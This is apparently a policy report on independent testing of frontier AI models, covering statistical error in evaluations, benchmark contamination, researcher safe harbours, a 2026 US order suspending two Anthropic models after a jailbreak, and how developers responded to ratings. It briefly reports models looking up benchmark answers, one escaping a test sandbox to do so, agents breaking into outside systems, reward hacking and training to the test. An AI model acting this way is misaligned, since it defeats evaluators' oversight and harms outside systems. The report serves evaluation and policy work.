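The joint assessment of Kimi K3 illustrates how little can be learned from ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, and a leading US model completed it six times in ten. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives a 95% range of about 2 to 40% for Kimi K3's true success rate and 31 to 83% for the US model's. More cautious formulas give slightly wider ranges. The two ranges overlap between 31% and 40%, so both models could have the same true rate.

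Models whose ranges overlap can still differ in ability. If these two were equally good, a difference at least as large as one success against six would occur about 6% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. For the other leading model, which succeeded seven times, the figure is 2%, even though its range (40 to 89%) also just touches Kimi K3's. Chance is a poor explanation for the overall gap, because UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3 did much worse in average steps and on ExploitBench.

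More attempts would show whether the two rates differ. If they stayed at 10% and 60% over 40 attempts each, their ranges would shrink to 4–23% and 45–74%, which do not overlap. Thirty extra attempts would cost about $2,550 at the $85 per run that UK AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.5, or about $36 at V4 Pro's $1.19 per run.

Repeating a test reduces only the error that comes from the model's varying performance. The tasks are a sample of those a tester could have chosen, and rerunning them doesn't show how the model would do on others. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.6 points from the choice of questions alone. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with an OpenAI model and got averages from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

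Setting the temperature to zero, so that a model always picks its most likely next token, doesn't remove the variation either. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent would differ by more than 4 points about one time in 20. Averaging five runs for each model would reduce that 4-point margin to about 2 points.

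Error bars don't account for differences in how a test is set up. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, plus or minus 0.9, in CAISI's evaluation and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. If 0.9 is the standard error of both scores, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 25. The institutes may have run the test differently the second time, but they don't explain the gap.

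### Private tasks against public ones

Keeping tasks private guards against contamination (the leak of answers into training data) and stops a model from looking up the answers during the test. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, examined successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, a public set of software problems. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes, the model had found the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the internet and to the record of past changes to the code, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the study did not favor the company's product.

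When a benchmark's tasks are public, other people can find mistakes in them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. A private benchmark such as CAISI's PortBench could have as many broken tasks without outsiders knowing.

Privacy also affects which host a monitor can use. Epoch AI says a developer's own API is a natural reference for how an open-weight model should perform, but often protects data less well than other hosts do. A tester that wants to keep its questions secret may therefore prefer another company's service, and risk testing a worse copy of the model. CAISI avoided this problem by running the Chinese models itself, but outsiders can't do that with closed models.

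I would trust a private test over a public one to measure a model's capability, because contamination and looking up answers can raise a public score by more than the gap between leading models' scores.

A score on a private benchmark deserves trust only if someone other than the benchmark's author has checked the tasks. CAISI could let UK AISI run PortBench, for example, or publish a random tenth of the tasks and release the rest once they are too easy to be useful. Running a public benchmark alongside the private one, as CAISI did with GPQA-Diamond, also lets outsiders check the set-up without seeing the private questions.

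### What monitors publish and what a repeat costs

Monitors differ widely in how much they let others check:

| Monitor | What it publishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 report | Eight public benchmarks, scaffold, token budgets, weight format, mathematics prompt, error margins | Transcripts; private software, hijacking and safeguard tasks |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 assessment | Number of attempts, token limit, 95% intervals on ExploitBench | Transcripts; how they reached the model |
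| Epoch AI, benchmarking hub | Prompts, temperatures and implementations for its own runs | The same control over scores it collects from others |
| METR, time horizons | 95% intervals, and enough data for others to recalculate the results | A precise upper limit for the strongest models |
| Shanghai AI Lab, 2025 report | Scores, message limits and thresholds | Repeat runs of the CyBench exercises; a calculation behind the cyber thresholds |
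| Concordia AI, launch post | Benchmark names and main results | The formula for the Risk Index |
| CAICT, 2025 report | Categories and overall findings | Scores for named models |

Detailed results like METR's are useful even to people who can't afford to run the tests. Fithian and ErnestScribbler both reanalysed METR's time horizons and found weaknesses in the method. Nobody could do the same with CAICT's overall percentages. Transcripts matter most for agent tests, because a final score doesn't show whether a model solved a problem or looked up the answer.

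The resources needed to repeat a test depend on what the tester wants to check. An *API-TAIL* audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. The full set of checks in Kimi's tool takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, or about 240 processor-hours.

Agent benchmarks cost more. At GPT-5.4 mini's listed prices, CAISI's token budgets cap the cost at $4.50 per hacking exercise and $2.25 per SWE-Bench Verified problem. One pass through all 285 exercises and 489 software problems would cost at most about $2,400. Five passes would cost up to $12,000, and a single pass with a model priced ten times as high would cost up to $24,000. A government institute can easily afford this, but a volunteer may not be able to. Chauvin and Le Merrer's paper mentions a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days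 because it cost $5 a day.

### A minimum record

A stranger could repeat most ratings with the following record:

- the exact model version, the host, the dates of the test and any filters in force, plus the weight format and a digital fingerprint of the files if the tester ran the weights
- the software and hardware that ran the model, where the tester controlled them
- every prompt and setting, including the temperature and reasoning level
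- the scaffold's code, the tools and internet access it allowed, and the budget, with the rule for counting tokens
- the version of the benchmark and a list of the tasks used, with a sample of any private ones
- the grading code, or the grader model's name, version and instructions
- the result of every attempt at every task, with refusals and technical errors counted separately
- the transcripts, and the method used to calculate the error margins

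Monitors should not publish transcripts that contain working attacks or instructions for making weapons, but they could share them with another institute and publish the rest. For closed models, the record should also include replies to a few of the nearly tied prompts, collected on the day of the test. Chauvin and Lalanne's team spent less than a cent per endpoint to find such prompts and record the replies. A second tester could send the same prompts to check whether the API had changed before paying for a full run. If the developer has retired the model, others can still use the transcripts to regrade its answers and look for cheating.

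## Who is allowed to test

Even with a complete record of a test, a second tester can repeat it on a closed model only if the provider will sell them access. The provider writes the contract for using the API and can refuse a customer or close an account. A government can also order the provider to stop serving some of its customers, as the US government did to Anthropic in June 2026.

### Safety testing under the terms of service

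A monitor that measures refusals sends a model hundreds of requests that the provider's usage policy forbids. The provider may not be able to tell the monitor from a customer who wants to build a weapon.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined the policies of seven developers. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks, and the companies did not state clearly when research would be exempt. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. In the one case they describe, Midjourney gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work.

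Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, but they withheld the details of most other cases to protect the researchers, so their paper doesn't show how common suspensions were. A count of suspensions would also miss the researchers who avoided risky tests. A suspended researcher can't use the account for other work either, which is a reason to study milder harms. A monitor that softened its biology questions to protect its account would learn little about the filters that matter most.

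Lawsuits are a more remote risk. A US developer could try to sue a tester under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. Longpre and colleagues cite OpenAI's allegation that the New York Times had hacked its model while researching it. OpenAI was defending itself in a copyright case, which is quite different from suing a safety researcher.

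The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover all AI research, as an executive of the security company HackerOne says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (2026).

Developers also run programmes for outside researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, looked at six developers and found that some subsidised API access. The companies chose who took part, so they could favour research that suited their priorities or threatened their business less.

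CyberScoop found that OpenAI vets the outsiders in its red-teaming network, who attack its models at its request, and may use some of them for only five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate OpenAI programme on safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy permits only the steps "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, and asks researchers to coordinate with the company before they publish. These rules suit someone who has found a single flaw, but not a monitor that needs hundreds of attempts to measure how often a jailbreak works.

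### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to offer two protections, a legal and a technical safe harbour. A company offering the legal one would not sue good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure rules. It would also make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts under the technical one, and would reinstate any it had suspended by mistake. Researchers would have to obey the law, protect users' privacy and report flaws promptly. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, although Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed this at the time.

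One objection to protecting researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions is that attackers would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that attackers would gain nothing by this, because protection would depend on what a person did, judged afterwards. Judging afterwards works for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for suspensions, because a provider that suspects a real attack wants to stop it at once.

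There are two proposed solutions to suspensions. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and give them traceable API keys, taking responsibility for any misuse. Or the company could offer a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent review. Advance vetting suits monitors better, because an appeal is of limited use to a monitor that wants to rate a new model in its first week.

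However, traceable keys could let a provider send a monitor's requests to a better-guarded model than the one customers get. A monitor could check for this by repeating a small part of each test from an ordinary account, though that account would have no protection.

### What developers have adopted

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", but Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

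In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. Its announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but does not name any company that had adopted the safe harbour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the same month, argues that a safe harbour should protect against suspensions as well as lawsuits, and that developers could commit to much of this by contract before any law requires it.

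The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to adopted rules for outside testing. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories promise to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing or publishing their findings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed this chapter in 2025, and Meta refused.

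| Arrangement | Whom it protects | From lawsuits | From suspension | Delay before publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Anyone who follows the disclosure rules | Yes | Reasonable efforts, with appeals | Usually 90 days for details of a flaw |
| HackerOne's framework | Good-faith testers of an adopter's own AI systems | Yes | Not among the announced commitments | No fixed period announced |
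| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators with access under the Code | Yes | Yes | At most 30 business days, except in exceptional cases |

The Code's promise has conditions, including that evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger public safety. A company can also withhold the free access if a model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one the company has already assessed.

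The larger gap is that the company selects the evaluators, using its own published criteria. A monitor that simply opens an account is not clearly covered, and one that has criticised the company may doubt that it would be accepted. The publication limit of thirty business days, or six weeks, is also long for this field. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 one week after its release.

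### Limits by country

Some monitors can't become customers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its products in China. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that Anthropic tightened its rule in September 2025 because some groups were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extends the ban to organisations controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate, including any entity more than 50% owned by companies based in those regions. One of Anthropic's reasons is that such entities could use its models to develop competing ones.

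Chinese monitors test US models anyway. Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 report and the ForesightSafety Bench both include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after tightening the rule. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI both use APIs, but neither appears to say who sold it access or whether the US developers agreed.

How monitors get access affects how far readers can trust their results. A cloud company or a partner abroad would probably supply the genuine model, but an unofficial reseller might not, as Zhang and colleagues found. Nothing suggests that these Chinese monitors used resellers. They could settle the question by naming their supplier, but they might then lose access.

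US and British testers don't have this problem with most Chinese models, because they can download the weights. China's draft export controls of October 2026 would leave that largely unchanged. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including the deployment of restricted models overseas. The draft does not cover access through websites, apps or APIs, and it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases.

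A foreign monitor could keep querying a closed Chinese model through its API, but might have more trouble accessing the same model on a server outside China. This matters if the monitor wants to keep its test questions from the developer.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for cyber defence.

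On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

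The cause was itself a safety test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, and the order did little to reduce the danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence.

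The government didn't publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such notices about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never one this broad.

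Observers disagreed about who was to blame. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a policy expert and former member of the Trump administration, who called the order "cartoonish". The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus replied that Anthropic had brought it on itself by describing its product as dangerous. Some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions.

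Access returned in stages:

- **26 June.** The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100, including federal agencies.
- **30 June.** The Commerce Department withdrew the controls. Its letter said that exports of the two models no longer needed a licence, including "deemed" exports, meaning releases to foreign nationals within the United States, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.
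- **1 July.** Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. At the same time, Anthropic promised the government that it would give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, share information about jailbreaks rapidly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. It also opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

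### What a monitor abroad can learn from it

A safe harbour would not have protected anyone from the US order in June, because a company's promise to researchers doesn't bind its government. Taken literally, the order also covered people from allied countries, including the staff of UK AISI, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, notes that the order could have stopped Anthropic's own employees in Canada and the United Kingdom from using the models.

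An account with a second supplier would not have helped. Anthropic had to re-enable the models on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so users had lost access there too.

Ordinary customers could switch models during the suspension. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find the tools that called the two models and disable or reroute them. A company that writes software with Fable 5 can make do with Opus 4.8 for three weeks, but a monitor measuring Fable 5 can't substitute results from Opus 4.8, because they describe a different model.

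Fable 5 was on sale for only about three days in the second quarter of 2026. A monitor that scheduled its quarterly tests for late June would have had to leave out the most capable model the public had been able to buy, and its report would have understated how capable frontier models were.

The interruption also made test results from before and after it harder to compare. Because the new classifier flags more routine coding work, a coding score from 10 June and one from 10 July could differ even though the model had not changed. Refusal rates from the first three days were measured on a product that Anthropic no longer sells.

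During the shutdown, outsiders could not check the new safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI has stopped publishing its results, so readers had only Anthropic's account of CAISI's findings until customers could test the model.

Monitors can limit the harm from losing access by running their most important tests in the first days after a release and saving every transcript. A US partner might also help a monitor outside the United States if a future order applied only to foreigners and the developer could check nationality. Neither measure would restore access to a model that the developer had switched off for everyone. Only published weights would allow testing to continue, so foreign monitors have more secure access to open-weight models than to closed US ones.

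### Access by law

A regulator with legal powers can test a model without the developer's consent. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model itself. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can do so when the information a company has supplied is insufficient or when the Act's scientific panel issues an alert about a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It can also request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. A company that refuses faces a fine.

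These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 yet. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after agents from both companies had broken into outside systems. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, which could be the first test of the power.

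Article 92 helps an outside monitor only indirectly. The monitor can't invoke it, but the Commission could appoint the monitor's staff as experts, and the monitor's published findings might help persuade the scientific panel to issue an alert. Because access under the law can include source code as well as APIs, an appointed expert could also examine things that no customer can.

The US state laws focus on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect at the start of 2027. The published safety frameworks give outside monitors more to compare and challenge, but the laws assign verification to the state. Singer and colleagues conclude that California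 still needs to strengthen its evaluation system.

Illinois goes furthest towards outside testing. Its law will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These auditors may learn much more about a company than a customer can, but the audit requirement does not oblige a developer to sell API access to a monitor it wants to exclude.

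## What developers did after being rated

A monitor can get access, run its tests and publish the results without changing anything a developer does. A rating has influenced a developer only if the developer changes its conduct afterwards, links the change to the rating, and would not have made it otherwise. Timing alone is weak evidence because developers release and revise models every few months, so some change will follow almost any rating. A developer's explanation is better evidence, though a company may prefer to present a change as its own idea. The hardest part is establishing what the developer would have done without the rating.

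Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 comes close to meeting this standard. Anthropic publicly linked its new classifier to the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found, and could hardly have built it before that discovery. But the researchers had found one flaw, not rated the model, and the US government's order also put pressure on Anthropic. Without the order, Anthropic might have decided that stopping a jailbreak it considered harmless wasn't worth blocking ordinary requests more often.

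### Moonshot's response to the Kimi K3 report

When UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, Moonshot AI was due to release the model's weights within four days. Moonshot released them as promised, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, but under a restrictive licence. TechInformed reports that some businesses selling access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that larger products must carry its branding. These terms protect Moonshot's revenue and would not deter a criminal.

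Moonshot may have considered the report and still kept to its schedule. The institutes had found Kimi K3 well behind the best US models at hacking, which was an argument for releasing it. They had also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Four days is very little time to retrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, though Moonshot could have delayed the release.

A change came three months later with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage that teaches a model particular kinds of work. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily during this training. The company traced the rise to security material in the model's general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for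 completing tasks successfully. Before the open release, Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test. The model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw and run code of its choice. The flaws are in real software such as the Linux kernel, with its protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's results for two other models as well:

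| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the extra training would have raised the score by 57 points without the removal, and the removal reduced that gain by only about a sixth. An attacker could also compensate by trying more often. If every attempt on every task had the same independent chance of success, the released model would solve about 94% of the tasks in five attempts, more than the version trained with the data solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help, but less than this.

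The removal made a difference to the open-weight frontier. The released version did not beat DeepSeek's model on this test, but the version trained without the removal would have.

Kimi K3's 33.3% on Moonshot's test and its 32% on ExploitBench in the UK–US report measure different things, so the first doesn't confirm the second. ExploitBench gives partial credit, and Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice there. Moonshot's test gives credit only for running such code, so its tasks were probably easier.

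Once Moonshot publishes the weights, outsiders can test the released model. They can't check the effect of the removal unless Moonshot also shares a version trained without the removal. A more useful test would be to train the released model on security data and measure how quickly the missing ability returns, because an attacker with the weights could do the same.

### Why Moonshot removed the data

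Maier's detailed account of the announcement attributes the decision to Moonshot's own measurements and mentions no outside test. Those measurements might be enough to explain the decision. Hacking ability had nearly tripled on Moonshot's test, which would have been a reason to act even if nobody had rated Kimi K3. The UK–US report gave Moonshot less reason to act, since it found that Kimi K3 was weak at the skill Moonshot later limited.

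Other outsiders had also tested Kimi K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found the model substantially more reliable in long hacking sessions than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew further scrutiny in August, when it escaped from a test sandbox (an isolated environment) to look up a benchmark's answers online. Even if outside testing did influence Moonshot, the influence may not have come from the UK–US report.

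Moonshot was under pressure from the US government too. US officials accused it of using banned Nvidia chips and of distilling Claude Fable 5, which means training its own model on Claude's answers. Moonshot denied the distillation charge, which Just Security considers technically weak. Just Security reports that officials nevertheless floated restrictions on access to Chinese models. A company facing such restrictions has a strong incentive to show that it takes misuse seriously.

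Chinese regulation is another plausible explanation. Before the UK–US report appeared, China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to their most advanced models, according to the US think tank CNAS (2026). The options included barring public release. Moonshot was not among the companies named, but it had good reason to expect any rules to apply to it. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" for open-weight models.

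China's draft export controls came out a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne reports that they would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. A week is too short to remove data from two stages of training and retrain the model, so the published draft can't have prompted the decision. Moonshot might have known about the controls in advance, but there is no evidence that it did.

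Any of these pressures could also have led Moonshot to keep the weights private. According to Tech Policy Press, a Chinese start-up that did so would lose the attention that open models bring, which helps it find investors and staff. Removing some data let Moonshot address the hacking risk and keep those benefits.

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. UK AISI and CAISI also compare open models with closed ones, but so do many others, and Moonshot relied on its own test. The rule is not very demanding. UK AISI had estimated that open-weight models trailed the cyber frontier by 4 to 7 months, so Moonshot could satisfy its rule while shortening the time defenders have to prepare.

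The Moonshot case therefore meets only the timing condition. The UK–US report may have added to the pressure on Moonshot, but nothing published so far shows that the company would have acted differently without it.

### Z.ai and DeepSeek

Z.ai also changed how it released a model after CAISI tested an earlier one. CAISI's July report found that GLM-5.2 never refused to develop exploits and answered many sensitive biology questions. In September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Z.ai had released the next version, GLM-5.3, in stages. A staged release can be a sensible response to such findings because it can give testers time to find problems before the developer publishes the weights, which it can't take back. But Z.ai was one of the three companies the Commerce Ministry had called in, so regulation is an even more plausible explanation here than in Moonshot's case.

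DeepSeek commissioned an assessment of V4 Pro from Concordia AI, whose monitoring platform had been rating DeepSeek's models uninvited since 2025. This is the nearest thing to a developer's response to Concordia AI's ratings. The free ratings might have led DeepSeek to trust Concordia AI, or to want a chance to explain itself. European law could also explain the decision, because the assessment's title refers to "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on those models in August 2026.

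Agreeing to a test also doesn't mean that a developer has fixed what earlier tests found. Jailbreaks were a serious weakness of DeepSeek's R1-0528 in CAISI's 2025 tests, and of its V4 Pro in tests nearly a year later. The attacks used in the two sets of tests differed too much to show whether DeepSeek had improved.

In October, Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which an AI agent games a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly. Outside testers also worry about this, but developers have a reason to fix it even without a bad rating, because customers want agents that do what they ask.

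### The AI Safety Index

Single cases like these are hard to interpret because so much else was happening at the time. Scorecards that grade the same companies repeatedly can show whether conduct improves overall. They rely mainly on public documents, so they also cover things that API tests can't assess, such as whistleblowing policies and promises to stop training.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in its summer edition, using evidence collected up to 3 June. It has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute also sent each company a survey about matters that public documents leave unclear. Seven outside reviewers graded each company from A to F in each domain against absolute standards. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators,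 and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in summer 2026 | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
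| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

Of the eight companies graded both times, one received a higher grade, three received the same grade and four received a lower one. Some of these changes may reflect tiny differences in score. OpenAI missed a C+, which requires 2.3 points, by 0.02, and Meta reached a D+, which requires 1.3, by 0.02. If the six domains count equally, a company's score rises by about 0.007 (0.3 divided by 42) when one reviewer raises one domain grade by a single step, usually 0.3 points, so three such changes would have restored OpenAI's C+.

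The scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell too far for that explanation. A D requires 1.0, so xAI lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53. Their conduct may have worsened, but the institute also changed its method slightly, adding two indicators to the current-harms domain, on major safety incidents and military use. Reviewers may also expect more as models become more dangerous, which would lower the grade of a company that does nothing new.

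The index records improvements as well as the lower grades. OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment, partly because it used a broader set of evaluations and more external testing. Google DeepMind's safety framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Meta's framework describes risks in more detail, and Anthropic has committed to third-party audits.

However, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These four companies have the highest grades, and all four returned the survey. If ratings had much influence on expensive commitments, that influence should have been visible among companies that care enough about the index to answer its questions. The companies might have weakened their pledges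 further without public scrutiny, but the index can't show that.

Legal deadlines could also explain the improvements. The institute itself notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. A framework required by law is poor evidence that a rating influenced the company.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, argues that the index does have an effect. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes his claim that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He points out that companies at first had little or no interest in taking part, but more than half now do. The index clearly caused that change, since there would be no survey without it. But answering questions about safety takes much less effort than improving it, and Tegmark has an interest in the claim about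 internal discussions being true.

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the survey. Mistral rejected the method behind its grade, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, even though their customers can build in the safety controls they need. The objection has some force for measures of safeguards that a provider runs, because the provider of an open-weight model doesn't control how other people run it. But it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published a full safety framework, which a company can do while also publishing its weights.

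### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

A second scorecard covers only companies' written promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) produced it for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, they scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

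Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these leading practices would score 51%.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
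| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The ceiling makes it harder for a company to argue that a stronger commitment is impractical, because at least one competitor has already made it. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy practices that other industries have used for decades. For example, only Anthropic documents a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve frameworks score zero for involving internal auditors.

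The best scores for risk analysis are much lower, so copying competitors would not help much there. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, so outsiders can't tell when a company has crossed one.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without clear justification. The *AI Safety Index* reached a similar conclusion a year later. Companies rarely explain such changes in a log, so it is hard to tell a reasonable correction from a retreat. Logged explanations could also show when an outside rating had prompted a change.

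These scores measure companies' written promises, but a company may break those promises or take precautions it never published. Anthropic came first on both scorecards, yet it later disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms for almost a year, which readers could not have learned from its public framework.

The law may also discourage the specific promises that SaferAI rewards. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A company that promises to "consider" a pause is harder to fine than one that promises to pause at a stated threshold. Developers could therefore write vaguer frameworks to avoid fines, even if reputational pressure leads them to write longer ones.

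### Training to the test

A developer can also respond to a rating by raising its score without improving much else, for example by training its model to refuse the exact jailbreaks that a monitor uses. Such training could explain why GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack in CAISI's tests but not every tailored one, though the tailored attacks may simply have been harder.

Monitors can detect training to the test by keeping a private set of questions similar to the public ones. Suppose a model refuses 40% of harmful requests on both sets. After the monitor publishes its results, the next version refuses 85% on the public set and 45% on the private one. Only about 5 points of the 45-point gain on the public set then reflect a general improvement, since that would have raised both scores.

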